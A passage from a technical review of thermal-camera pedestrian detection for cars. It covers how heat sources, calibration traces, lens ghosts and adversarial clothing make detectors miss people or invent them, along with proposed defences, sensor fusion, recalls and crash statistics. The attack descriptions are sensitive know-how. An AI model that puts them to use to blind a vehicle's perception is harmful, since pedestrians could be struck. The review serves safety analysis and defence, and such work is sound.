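The Boson's 100% result warrants more caution. In the static night test, the team set the camera's plateau limit above the range of the image's histogram to trigger linear behaviour, as a stand-in for a scene with widely varying temperatures. The result therefore shows how the camera performs with an unfavourable setting, not how often a camera with its usual settings would miss someone.

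The weather was also unfavourable. Average scene temperatures were 26 to 28 °C at night and 31 to 33 °C by day, so pedestrians had little contrast with the background to begin with. On a freezing night, a face 30 °C warmer than the wall behind it would be about 32 grey levels brighter, even with a grey scale covering 0 to 240 °C. A thick coat only 8 °C warmer than the wall would be 8 or 9 levels brighter, so winter would improve detection of the face more than of the body.

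The team ran the experiments in a few controlled outdoor settings, with cameras on a small ground vehicle and on a car. They analysed the recorded images, but did not connect the detectors to a tracker or to brakes, or test a production vehicle. In simulation, two detectors that combined thermal and colour images also lost accuracy.

The study also does not establish how often ordinary traffic causes such misses. Researchers could estimate this from the 16-bit images in FLIR ADAS by comparing the miss rate in frames that contain a hot exhaust with the rate in similar frames without one. They could then remove the exhaust digitally, repeat the conversion and count how many previously missed pedestrians the detector now detects.

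### Traces left by calibration

Shutterless correction relies on the scene changing as the car moves. A hot object that stays in the same part of the image breaks this assumption. For example, a car may follow a lorry for several minutes while the lorry's exhaust hardly moves in the frame. The software then treats some of the exhaust's heat as sensor drift and subtracts it.

Suppose the exhaust raises a pixel's value by 500 units and the software attributes a tenth of that to drift. The software then subtracts 50 units from that pixel, and keeps doing so after the lorry has gone and the pixel shows ordinary road. The road there looks colder than it is, so a dark patch in the shape of the exhaust remains until a later calibration removes it. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, cameras usually recalibrate every two to five minutes.

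The detectors often reported a pedestrian where the image contained only a person-shaped patch, even though the patch was darker than its surroundings. This fits their reliance on shape. Such a patch could also darken a real pedestrian who walks into that part of the image, but the team measured only false detections.

In outdoor tests at night with stationary cameras, the false detection rate reached 100% for the T2S and the XK-C130 and 90% for the Boson. By day, when the background was warmer, the Boson's rate fell to 73% and the other two stayed at 100%. A car then carried the cameras 500 m at 40 km/h, after the heat source had gone. During the drive, the false detection rates across the three detectors were at least 91.8% for the T2S, 83.6% for the XK-C130 and 55.1% for the Boson.

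The Boson was the most vulnerable of the three cameras to contrast compression at 40 km/h but the least vulnerable to calibration traces. The team tested it under different conditions from the other two, so this ranking may not hold under the same conditions. Still, a carmaker could not choose a camera based on only one of these tests.

A car travelling at 40 km/h takes 45 seconds to cover 500 m. A false pedestrian that lasts that long would easily meet a tracker's requirement of five consecutive detections. But a calibration trace stays the same size and in the same place on the sensor, whereas the image of a real standing pedestrian doubles in height as the car approaches from 50 m to 25 m, which takes just over two seconds at this speed.

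A tracker could use this difference to reject the trace, but position alone is not a safe test, because a pedestrian on a collision course can also stay in nearly the same direction from the car. The image of that pedestrian would still grow. Bhupathiraju and colleagues did not test any such check, and their results apply to detections in single images.

Closing a shutter during calibration should prevent this kind of trace, because the camera then measures the shutter instead of the road. However, it would bring back the gaps in the video.

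### Reflections in the lens

Radiation from a strong source can reflect between the surfaces of a lens and form a faint second image, called a ghost, on the opposite side of the picture's centre. In an ordinary camera, the ghost usually has the shape of the aperture, often a polygon. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that in a thermal camera the ghost can keep the shape of the source, so a suitably shaped source can produce a false pedestrian.

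This is the weakest of the three effects in practice. According to the slides by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, the ghosts in the T2S and the XK-C130 were too faint to cause a detection. In the Boson, they caused detections only when the heat source was very close. The team limited the moving test to 2.5 km/h for safety.

The table compares that test with the highest success rates that the team obtained by adding calibration traces and ghosts digitally to FLIR images.

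| Share of images with a false pedestrian | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration trace, simulated | 93.9% | 91.3% | 100% |
| Lens ghost, simulated | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Lens ghost, real Boson moving at 2.5 km/h | 28% | 24% | 76% |

With a stationary Boson camera, real ghosts succeeded in 61% to 100% of images, depending on the detector, the light and the distance. The simulation therefore approximates the most favourable case for an attacker fairly well, but it is unreliable for a moving vehicle, where the ghost shifts and changes size.

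The contrast tests and the laboratory measurements of ghosts also used opposite settings on the Boson. The team set the plateau limit above the image's histogram to make contrast fade, but below it to measure ghosts, because linear scaling would have made the ghosts fade as well. A camera that is badly affected by one of these problems may therefore be less affected by the other.

### Three changes to the processing

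Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose three changes, one for each weakness. Each acts on the image before it reaches the detector, so the detector needs no retraining.

| Weakness | Proposed change | Result | Check on ordinary scenes | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast compression | Ignore sharp spikes in the histogram when scaling the image | Pedestrian found 96% to 100% of the time | 565 images looked almost the same | None reported |
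| Calibration trace | Pause a pixel's correction if it keeps growing | Trace suppressed | One pedestrian for five minutes | None reported |
| Lens ghost | Darken the area opposite a very hot object | Ghost suppressed in all cases | None reported | None reported |

The first change works because a hot object at a nearly uniform temperature produces a narrow spike in the histogram. In the motorcycle example, the camera would ignore the exhaust, which would appear white, and scale the rest of the scene from 10 to 40 °C again, restoring the full 68 levels between the pedestrian and the wall.

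The team tested this with Faster R-CNN and a pedestrian standing still next to the heat source. They took 100 images at each of four distances, and the detection rate was 96.3% at 20 m, 98.1% at 15 m and 100% at 10 and 5 m. The paper's introduction says that the change cut the fall in mAP from 50% to 4%, but the section on defences reports only detection rates.

To check for side effects, they applied the change to 565 FLIR images that contained only ordinary heat sources such as sunlight. The resulting images had an average structural similarity of 0.96 (1 means identical) to those from normal plateau equalization. This is reassuring, but similarity over a whole image is weak evidence of how the change affects a pedestrian who fills 1% of it. The miss rate on those 565 images would be a better measure. It would also be useful to compare the change with a much simpler rule that ignores the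 hottest 1% of pixels, since that rule might work nearly as well.

The second change is based on the assumption that real drift fluctuates, whereas a hot object pushes the correction steadily upwards. When a pedestrian stood in front of the camera for five minutes, the software paused the correction for only 3.6 seconds, because small body movements kept interrupting the rise. Faster R-CNN's confidence score for the pedestrian remained at 92%. In their slides, Bhupathiraju and colleagues call this figure detection accuracy, which is a different measure. A camera warming up after a cold start could also drift steadily in one direction, and the new rule might then leave real errors uncorrected. This would be simple to test in a climate chamber.

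The third change could do the most harm. The software finds any area hot enough to cause a noticeable ghost and darkens the area opposite. Bhupathiraju and colleagues point out that people are too cool to trigger this, but the software could still fade a real pedestrian in the opposite area, such as a child on the right of the image when an exhaust is in the matching position on the left. It would be safer for the software to mark the area as doubtful and leave the pixels alone, so that the vehicle could look for the person in other ways.

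The three changes also affect one another. For example, restoring contrast makes ghosts stronger, which is why Bhupathiraju and colleagues warn in their slides that fixing one weakness can strengthen another. The paper reports each result separately and gives no miss rate or false detection rate with all three changes running at once.

The team also did not report any adaptive attacks. Each change responds to a particular sign, such as a narrow spike or a long steady rise, and an attacker who knew this would try to avoid producing it. The success rates are therefore best read as results against the original attacks. Natural heat sources can also lack these signs. For example, a lorry's exhaust system with a wide range of temperatures may not produce a narrow spike.

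Another option is to give the detector the raw 14-bit values, which are not rescaled when a hot object appears elsewhere in the scene. This could make the detector less accurate in ordinary scenes, as it did for YOLOX in the tests by Lee and colleagues. A vehicle could run a second detector on raw values only when the frame contains something very hot, though that would require more computation.

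### The manufacturers' response

The changes to calibration and equalization need access to the camera's internal software, so in most cases only the manufacturer can make them. Bhupathiraju and colleagues had informed the makers of the tested cameras but not received a reply when they wrote the paper. In University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat*, the project's leader, Sara Rampazzi, says she does not expect one, because the companies are often secretive about their technology. heise online's *Study*, a press report on the work, also mentions no reply.

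A manufacturer that has said nothing about the problem may still have changed its software, or its newer cameras may never have been vulnerable. The three cameras in the study did not include Tura, Teledyne FLIR's current automotive camera. Without a statement from the manufacturer or an independent test, a carmaker has no basis for assuming that Tura has or lacks the Boson's weaknesses.

### Electromagnetic interference

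A camera's cables and circuits can act as unintended antennas for radio-frequency interference, and the voltages they pick up can alter the signal between the image sensor and the processor. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) describes how this can corrupt an ordinary camera's raw data without triggering an alarm.

There is much less evidence for thermal cameras. In 2022, Haoxiang Zhang and colleagues published an experiment on a thermal imaging sensor. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, it showed that interference could interrupt the sensor's data transmission and cause numerical errors. This is evidence that the image can fail or become corrupted, but not that an attacker can erase one pedestrian from an otherwise normal thermal image while a car is moving.

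Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed more than 80 publications on deliberate interference with many kinds of device, including the 2022 experiment. Most attacks required physical access or a position close to the target. The review found that researchers had rarely verified their frequent assumption that stronger equipment would extend the range. Moving vehicles are harder targets because the strength of the interference depends on distance and angle.

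Carmakers already test electronics for electromagnetic compatibility, the ability to work properly amid the interference they are likely to meet. Jiang and colleagues warn that passing these tests does not make a device secure, because an attacker can look for a weakness the tests do not cover. They also found that most papers on attacks suggest defences, such as shielding and filters, without testing them.

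A reasonable first test would be to expose a thermal camera to interference in a shielded chamber while it records a warm target, and to check whether it reports every corrupted frame. If it does, the vehicle can treat the interference as a camera fault and stop relying on the image. An unreported corrupted frame would be more dangerous, because the detector would process it as if it were valid.

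## Experiments on combining thermal cameras with other sensors

When a thermal camera misses a pedestrian, another sensor can compensate only if it detects the pedestrian at that moment and the vehicle's software gives that detection enough weight. Experiments with pairs of thermal and ordinary cameras show that neither condition is guaranteed.

### Three ways to combine images

Image-level fusion adds the thermal image to the three colour channels of an ordinary image as a fourth channel and feeds the result to one network. The first layer mixes the two images using weights that stay fixed after training, so later layers receive only the mixture, even when a pedestrian is clear in one image and absent from the other. *Aligned Radiometric RGB-Thermal Fusion for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening* (2026), a study of building inspection by drone, notes that fusion this early needs measures against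 interference between the two images.

In feature-level fusion, separate layers extract edges and shapes from each image, and later layers combine these features. For each frame, many of these networks calculate how much weight to give each image. When the images disagree, the result depends on what the network learned during training about how reliable each one is.

Decision-level fusion runs two complete detectors and merges their bounding boxes using a rule. ProbEn, which Chen and colleagues published in 2022, combines the detectors' probabilities. If a pedestrian is considered equally likely to be present or absent beforehand, this means multiplying the odds. For example, if the thermal detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) and the visible-light detector gives 0.6 (1.5 to 1), the combined odds are 13.5 to 1, a score of 0.93. If the second score is only 0.2, the combined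 score falls to 0.69. The rule assumes that the scores are calibrated and that the detectors err independently. A practical advantage of decision-level fusion is that engineers can log every disagreement, because each detector has its own output.

### When only the thermal image is wrong

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested whether an intact visible image protects a fusion model from heat sources that disrupt a thermal camera's processing. They repeated their simulations on FLIR image pairs, disturbing only the thermal image in each pair. They tested two fusion models, a Faster R-CNN with four input channels and DAMSDet, a transformer that fuses features. The table compares both with the thermal-only Faster R-CNN from the same study.

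| | Thermal only | Image-level fusion | Feature-level fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian mAP before | 0.73 | at least 0.94 | at least 0.94 |
| Fall under contrast compression | more than 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Highest rate of false pedestrians from lens ghosts | 100% | 91.1% | 98.0% |

The image-level model's mAP ended below 0.2, so the visible image gave it almost no protection. DAMSDet kept an mAP of at least 0.63, an improvement on the thermal-only detector but still a large drop. Two models are too few to show that the level of fusion caused the difference, since their networks also differ in other ways.

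The disturbance probably hid many people whom the ordinary camera had recorded in daylight. In a widely used FLIR test set, 702 of the 1,013 image pairs were taken in daytime. If the pairs in this experiment had a similar mix, losing every night-time pedestrian would have lowered the mAP by only about a third. Separate results for day and night would show whether this explanation is correct.

Calibration traces produced false pedestrians in at most 56.4% of images with one fusion model and 69.7% with the other, compared with more than 90% for the thermal-only detectors. Ghosts were harder to reject. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute this to ghosts being brighter than their surroundings, like most pedestrians at night, whereas calibration traces are darker.

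Detection performance fell much less for cars than for pedestrians, by 0.10 with image-level fusion and 0.18 with DAMSDet. The paper's abstract reports a 45% loss for fusion models, which matches the image-level model's average over pedestrians and cars but understates its loss on pedestrians.

### Why networks learn to rely on heat

A network can learn from its training data to ignore a good visible-light image. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Mode Multiplexer*, examined the standard KAIST, FLIR and CVC-14 datasets. Pedestrians appear in both the visible and thermal images by day, and mainly in the thermal image at night. Almost no scenes include a person who is visible only to the ordinary camera. A network can therefore do well in training by detecting pedestrians only where the thermal image shows a warm shape.

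To test for this habit, Kim and colleagues collected 1,000 image pairs that include people whose heat a thermal camera cannot detect, such as people behind a window or firefighters in protective clothing. The table gives the average precision (AP) of models trained on FLIR.

| Model | FLIR test images | People without a thermal outline |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway Fusion | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| CFT | 0.84 | 0.05 |
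| Uncertainty-guided model | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Causal Mode Multiplexer | 0.88 | 0.57 |

The last model is the researchers' own correction of the third. It calculates one score from all the data and another from the thermal image alone, with neutral values in place of everything else. If the separate visible and thermal predictions disagree, it subtracts the second score from the first:

corrected score = score from both images − score from heat alone

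This removes the part of the score that depends only on whether a warm shape is present. When the predictions agree, the model uses the full score. The correction caused little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. When the model was trained and tested on KAIST, its miss rate fell from 10.1% to 9.6% by day and rose from 5.1% to 5.9% at night.

The test images showed only eight volunteers at up to 15 m, and a person behind a window is rarely in a car's path. But a person can also be visible only to the ordinary camera during thermal crossover, when the background appears about as warm as they do. Testing the correction on pairs of thermal and ordinary images recorded on summer evenings would show whether it works in this case, which is more relevant to driving.

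### Missing and misaligned images

A fusion model may also have to work with only one camera. *Hybrid Attention for Robust RGB-T Pedestrian Detection in Real-World Conditions* (Rathinam, Pauly and colleagues, 2024) replaced one image of each KAIST pair with black. The paper's own model, HA-MLPD, uses a map of the missing areas to compare features across the two images where both are available and rely on the remaining image elsewhere. The table gives the miss rate averaged over settings that allow from one false detection per hundred images to one per image.

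| Model | Both images | No visible image | No thermal image | No thermal image, at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBNet | 8% | 56% | 80% | 100% |
| AR-CNN | 9% | 18% | 77% | 98% |
| MLPD | 8% | 16% | 24% | 39% |
| HA-MLPD | 5% | 15% | 21% | 31% |
| SSD, trained on the remaining image type only | – | 21% | 35% | 54% |

The first three models look almost equally good when they receive both visible and thermal images. Without the thermal image, MBNet and AR-CNN missed more than twice as many people as a simple detector trained only on visible images. A carmaker would not discover this if it tested only with both cameras working.

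The hybrid-attention study also simulated cameras whose views only partly overlap. When the thermal image covered the central 39% of the scene, AR-CNN missed 58% of pedestrians, again more than the visible-only detector's 35%, while HA-MLPD missed 12%. HA-MLPD's average advantage over MLPD was 5.3 percentage points. Training on images with random parts blacked out accounted for 3.9 of those points, and the comparison mechanism accounted for the rest.

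Rathinam and colleagues acknowledge that their model depends on a correct map of the missing areas. A black image is easy to recognise, but a thermal image with compressed contrast or a false pedestrian looks complete, so the map would mark it as usable.

Fusion can fail even when both images are complete if they are misaligned. According to *Strip-Fusion* (2026), common causes of misalignment are the distance between the cameras and differences in resolution and field of view. Shi, Li and He (2026), in *Shifting Focus by Reliability*, measured the effect by shifting one image of each FLIR pair relative to the other. The mAP of the fusion model ICAFusion fell from 0.83 with no shift to 0.78 at 2 pixels, 0.61 at 4, 0.29 at 8 and 0.10 at 16.

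Shifts of this size can easily occur on a car. For two cameras a distance b apart, aligned for objects at distance D, a person at distance d is out of place by

shift = F · b · (1/d − 1/D)

where F is the focal length in pixels, about 690 for a camera with 640 pixels across 50°. Suppose the thermal camera is on the bumper, 0.7 m below the ordinary camera, and the software aligns the images for 60 m. A person at 30 m is then 8 pixels out of place. If the cameras are 10 cm apart behind the windscreen, the error is about one pixel, which is an argument for the infrared window that Jobert and colleagues built into theirs. The bumper camera's shift is mostly vertical and may do less harm to a tall, narrow figure than a sideways one. Timing can cause a sideways shift. If a car turns at 20° a second and its cameras record a thirtieth of a second apart, the images differ by 8 or 9 pixels.

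*Strip-Fusion* uses separate visible and thermal outputs and matches the bounding boxes afterwards, which reduces the need for exact alignment. Software could also correct the shift between the two images for each person if radar supplied the distance to that person.

### Adjusting the balance between damaged images

Shi and colleagues also simulated faults in both images at once, choosing the type and severity at random. Their nine thermal faults include fixed-pattern noise, dead pixels and ghosts, which are closer to real thermal problems than the photographic corruptions Medeiros and colleagues tested. Four models that fuse images or features scored 0.82 to 0.84 on clean FLIR images but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the damaged ones. ProbEn, which combines the decisions of separate detectors, fell from 0.80 to 0.45. Separate detectors may therefore be slightly less accurate in good conditions but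 more accurate when images are damaged, though one decision-level method is not enough to establish a rule.

Shi and colleagues then trained a small additional network to estimate the type and severity of the damage in each image and adjust the fusion layers accordingly. ICAFusion's score on damaged images rose from 0.41 to 0.61. A fixed adjustment, the same for every image, reached 0.58, so most of the gain came from training on damaged images. In a lighter version, the fixed adjustment reached 0.49 and the variable one 0.58, so estimating the damage mattered more there.

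The method adds about a tenth to the processing time. Two methods that repair the images first took more than 325 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels over 5 m, and scored lower. But the adjustment hardly helped with misalignment, because each image looked normal on its own. The researchers have not yet tested it on labelled examples of naturally occurring camera faults.

*TriNetra* (2026) applies a similar idea to surveillance. Its detector and tracker both use a score for how reliable the thermal image is. The score improved detection in damaged thermal images but did not improve tracking, which braking depends on.

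### One object that disturbs both cameras

A second camera gives less protection against an attacker who targets both cameras. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that a single object defeated a visible-light detector in 73.33% of cases and an infrared detector in 69.17%. If both figures refer to the same cases, the detectors failed together in at least 42.5% of them, since the two rates add up to 142.5%, and in at most 69.17%.

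*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes a more direct test of models that combine visible and thermal images. Volunteers wore adversarial clothing, clothing with a random pattern, or ordinary clothes. The adversarial clothing evaded detectors with several fusion designs in different scenes and at different distances and angles. The comparison with other clothes makes this better evidence than a test of the adversarial clothing alone. The images were taken with a phone and a thermal camera, but not from a moving car, so the effect on braking is unknown.

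### The arithmetic of redundancy

Even without an attack, two sensors give less protection than their separate miss rates suggest. Suppose that at night a thermal detector misses 5% of pedestrians and a visible-light detector misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, of cases. If the misses have a correlation ρ, the joint miss rate is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

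For these two miss rates the square root is 0.087, which gives:

| Correlation | Both miss | Visible-light detector also misses, when the thermal one has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 72% |
| 0.46 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second detector fails in nearly three-quarters of the cases where the vehicle needs it.

Such a correlation can arise even if neither sensor affects the other. Suppose 10% of encounters take place in dense fog, where the thermal detector misses 45% of people and the visible-light detector misses 80%. In the other 90%, which take place in clear air, they miss 0.6% and 13%. Overall, they still miss about 5% and 20%. If their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both detectors miss the same person in 0.08% of encounters in clear air and 36% in fog, or about 3.7% overall. An operator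 that kept its vehicles out of dense fog would remove nearly all the joint misses in this example.

The sensors can also miss the same pedestrian because the person is far away or mostly hidden by a parked car, or because the scene is unlike the training images. ICAFusion, trained on FLIR, scored only 0.32 on the thermal-labelled version of the Grenoble set and 0.31 on M3FD, so adding a visible image did not solve the problem of new cities. Both cameras may also miss the same people on a summer evening, because thermal crossover can coincide with fading daylight.

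To measure the correlation between thermal and visible-light misses, researchers would run a separate detector for each sensor on the same pedestrians and count the people both miss. The fused model's scores alone don't give this count. The count also needs labels for people who are hard to see in either image, or it will leave out the most important cases.

### Detections from the thermal camera alone

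Ignoring thermal detections that the visible-light camera does not confirm could reduce false pedestrian detections, but at night it would remove most of the reason for having a thermal camera. In the KAIST tests, the thermal-only SSD missed 12.6% of pedestrians at night and the visible-only SSD missed 53.9%. A vehicle that required both detectors to find a person would miss at least 53.9%, and about 60% if the detectors' misses were independent.

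Accepting every detection from either camera has the opposite drawback, because it also accepts the false detections from both. Aaryan and Zhou (2026), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, warn that a false pedestrian detection from the thermal camera can dominate the decision when a system relies on thermal evidence simply because the visible image is dark. They recommend checking for inconsistencies between sensors while accounting for the conditions in which each is reliable.

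Such a check could use the odds rule. Suppose a thermal detection has a score of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, and the visible-light detector finds nothing. If that detector misses 54% of pedestrians in the dark and rarely reports false ones, its failure to find a pedestrian multiplies the odds by about 0.54, which lowers the score only to 0.83. In good light, where it might miss just 5% of nearby pedestrians, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.05 and lowers the score to 0.31. The vehicle would therefore give an unconfirmed thermal detection more weight at night than in good daylight.

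On a dark road, this calculation still cannot distinguish a person from a false thermal image that resembles one. The vehicle could slow down gently while it gathers more frames, and brake hard only if another kind of sensor confirms the detection.

### What radar and lidar add

Radar and lidar are better suited to that check than an ordinary camera because both emit their own signal and measure distance. Radar emits radio waves and also measures speed directly, while lidar emits laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional set of points. When a thermal image contains a ghost or calibration trace, there is no corresponding object on the road to reflect either signal.

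A missing radar echo does not prove that the road is empty. Bhupathiraju and colleagues point out that radar copes better with bad weather but lacks fine spatial resolution. A radar with an angular resolution of 2°, for example, cannot separate objects less than about 2 m apart at 60 m, so a pedestrian's echo can merge with the much stronger echo of a parked car beside them. The difference in speed may help to separate the two if the pedestrian is walking towards or away from the radar, but it helps less if the pedestrian is standing still or crossing at right angles.

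Lidar has finer resolution than radar, but fog and rain scatter and absorb its pulses, which have to travel to the pedestrian and back. In dense fog, lidar, ordinary cameras and thermal cameras may all lose range together. Counting them as three independent safeguards would greatly overstate the protection, and most of the remaining evidence would have to come from the coarser radar data.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues discuss radar and lidar as possible checks but did not test either against the disturbances they studied. Shi and colleagues used only thermal and visible images, as did Rathinam and colleagues. The VSI track trials did include radar, but they did not measure how often the sensors missed the same person or how the software resolved disagreements. Aaryan and Zhou list as an open problem whether fusion can be trusted when someone manipulates the thermal image.

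A useful experiment would record thermal, visible-light, radar and lidar data from the same encounters with pedestrians, including some in fog, on summer evenings and beside parked cars. Researchers could then disable or disturb one sensor at a time and count how many pedestrians the system as a whole detects early enough to stop. They would also need to run the system on empty roads to measure how often it brakes unnecessarily.

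## Records from vehicles in service

Ordinary cars have carried thermal cameras for about twenty years, mostly to warn drivers about people and animals ahead at night. A few robotaxis now use them to drive. Records from these vehicles could show how the cameras perform in real traffic, but the records that companies and regulators have published contain little about the cameras.

### Who uses thermal cameras on the road

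Driver night vision is the oldest use and by far the largest. Teledyne FLIR's president told FenderBender, in *Teledyne FLIR OEM Launches New Thermal Longwave Infared Camera at CES* (2026), that the company had made more than one million thermal camera modules for driver warning systems in twenty years. This is the supplier's count of modules produced, and many of the cars fitted with them have probably been scrapped. In BMW's system, software searches the thermal image for people and larger animals and warns the driver, who has to brake.

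Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, is the clearest case of thermal cameras on a self-driving vehicle. In an interview for *Zoox gets more different with thermal cameras*, its chief technology officer, Jesse Levinson, described four cameras at the corners of the vehicle. He said that they can detect a person behind a cloud of steam, which can block the view of ordinary cameras and lidar. A Zoox employee told The Robot Report that the company's test vehicles carry the same sensors, and FLIR confirms that it supplies the cameras. Zoox's driverless robotaxis operate on public roads, so the cameras are in service, but their presence does not show how much the software relies on them.

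The R2, a robotaxi from the Chinese company Didi, is at an earlier stage. Gasgoo's *Didi & Raytron Advance Thermal Imaging for Next-Gen Robotaxis in 2026* (2026), written by the camera's supplier, Raytron, announces that Didi has unveiled the R2 with a thermal camera. The article calls the R2 mass-produced but does not show that it is carrying passengers.

Raytron claims that the camera can detect pedestrians up to 300 m away. With its 12-micrometre pixels, the camera would need a lens with a focal length of about 42 mm for a person 1.7 m tall to cover 20 rows at that distance, and its view would then be only about 10° wide. If 10 rows were enough, the view could be about 20° wide, which is still too narrow to watch the pavements at a junction. The 300 m figure may be correct for a camera that looks straight down the road, but Raytron does not specify the lens or the detection rate.

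The same article includes a rare account of what each sensor detected in a real encounter. Didi Autonomous Driving's chief executive, Zhang Bo, described a road test in which a drunk person lay beside a dimly lit road. The ordinary cameras missed the person and the lidar returned only a few ambiguous points, but the thermal camera detected the person's heat at 100 m and the vehicle slowed down. The example plausibly shows the thermal camera's value, but a company can choose its best case, and Zhang did not say how many people the thermal camera missed.

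Teledyne FLIR also says that driverless vehicles use its cameras, but the FenderBender article does not name the vehicles, which may be Zoox's. *Zoox gets more different with thermal cameras* was written by someone who once evaluated such cameras for Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, but that does not show that Waymo's robotaxis carry them.

### Insurance claims from cars with night vision

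The best outcome data come from insurers. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) compared claims for BMWs with and without various options. BMW's night-vision package included adaptive headlights, which turn with the road, so the table also shows results for those headlights alone. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of claim | Night vision with adaptive headlights | Adaptive headlights alone |
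|---|---|---|
| Damage to the insured car | −4.7% (−8.9% to −0.2%) | −1.2% |
| Damage to other people's vehicles and property | −17.2% (−24.1% to −9.8%) | −8.4% |
| Injuries to other people | −14.6% (−32.1% to +7.3%) | −7.9% |

Cars with night vision had about 10% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than cars with adaptive headlights alone (0.828/0.916 = 0.90). But most of those claims presumably come from hitting other vehicles, which a pedestrian warning would be unlikely to prevent. The third row combines injuries to pedestrians with injuries to people in other cars, and its result is compatible with no effect.

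Part of the difference is probably because people who pay for night vision drive differently. The institute adjusted for the driver's age, sex and marital status and for where the car was kept, but not for how much the person drove at night. It also had no information on crash type. An older bulletin by the Highway Loss Data Institute found fewer damage claims for Mercedes cars with Night View Assist. Early versions of that system used near-infrared light, so those results may have nothing to do with thermal cameras.

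The BMW study was also far too small to measure pedestrian deaths. Cars with night vision made up less than 1% of its 8 million insured vehicle-years, or under 80,000. At 12,000 miles a year, that is less than a billion miles. The US rate in 2025 was 2.03 pedestrian deaths per billion miles (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026, *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*). At that rate, the BMWs with night vision would have been involved in about two pedestrian deaths, too few to detect an effect even if the cameras prevented half of them.

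In *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among cars with ordinary pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB), but no difference at night on roads without streetlights. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). If carmakers begin to link thermal cameras to the brakes, IIHS could repeat this comparison between cars of the same model with and without the camera. It would need to analyze unlit roads separately again, because the overall figure hid the lack of improvement there.

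### Crashes, recalls and investigations

In 2018, an Uber test car without a thermal camera struck and killed Elaine Herzberg at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Advocates of thermal cameras often cite her death, and SPIE's *Autonomous vehicle industry remains cool to thermal imaging* reports that many remote-sensing experts think a thermal camera would probably have identified her in time. A thermal image might have corrected the classification, but the software would still have had to predict her path and brake.

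Zoox's records are more relevant because its vehicles carry thermal cameras. On 8 May 2025 in San Francisco, a person on an electric scooter hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the person. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox explains that a vehicle that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could lose track of someone lying right next to it.

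A person on the ground beside a vehicle is warm and very close. The thermal cameras may still have had a blind spot there, the detector may have failed to recognise someone lying down, or the tracker may have dropped a correct detection. Each problem would need a different remedy. Zoox fixed the defect with a software update in less than two weeks, which makes a blind spot less likely, but the company does not name a sensor in the recall report.

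A second recall involved smoke. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard and stopped. A remote worker helped it reverse out. Zoox updated the software on all 105 affected robotaxis by 15 July. Campbell (2026), in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, notes that NHTSA had recently called on companies to improve how driverless cars respond to emergencies.

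In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes a defect in which its software might not detect smoke. Thermal cameras see through smoke, so they are poor at detecting it, although they should record the heat of a fire. Zoox left the field for the cause blank, so the report does not show what the thermal cameras recorded or whether the software used that data.

Some Zoox vehicles have also braked hard unnecessarily, which led to collisions. NHTSA closed its investigation after Zoox updated the software in November 2024. A false obstacle in a thermal image could cause such braking, but so could an error in another sensor or in the prediction of someone's path.

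Neither the scooter recall nor the smoke recall mentions deliberate interference. This is only weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because an attack might look like an ordinary error. If a patterned coat hid someone from the detector, a crash report would probably describe a pedestrian the vehicle failed to detect. Without the thermal images, an investigator could not tell whether the coat or a warm wall had caused the failure.

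### How many miles would be enough

Companies often point to the distance their vehicles have driven without a death. The zero-failure bound used for track runs also applies to mileage. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the number of miles needed without a death is

M = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts the US rate in 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death, or about 431 million with one, to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. At the older figure of 1.09, the distance without a death is 275 million miles.

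NHTSA's newer estimate, for January to June 2026, is 1.02, which would require 294 million miles (Fox 32 Chicago, *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026*, 2026). The rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05 (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, 2026), and the full-year rate was 1.10. Because a first-half rate can be lower than the full-year rate, the full-year 2025 figure is the better benchmark for now.

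Even 272 million miles would show only that the fleet is no worse than the average for all American driving, which includes drunk drivers and old cars. It would provide very little evidence about safety for pedestrians in the dark, because pedestrians made up only about 18% of NHTSA's estimated road deaths for 2025, and some of those pedestrians died in daylight. The next table repeats the calculation for rarer kinds of death, using rates per mile of all driving, day and night.

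| Kind of death | US deaths per billion miles | Miles without such a death |
|---|---|---|
| Any road death | 11.0 | 272 million |
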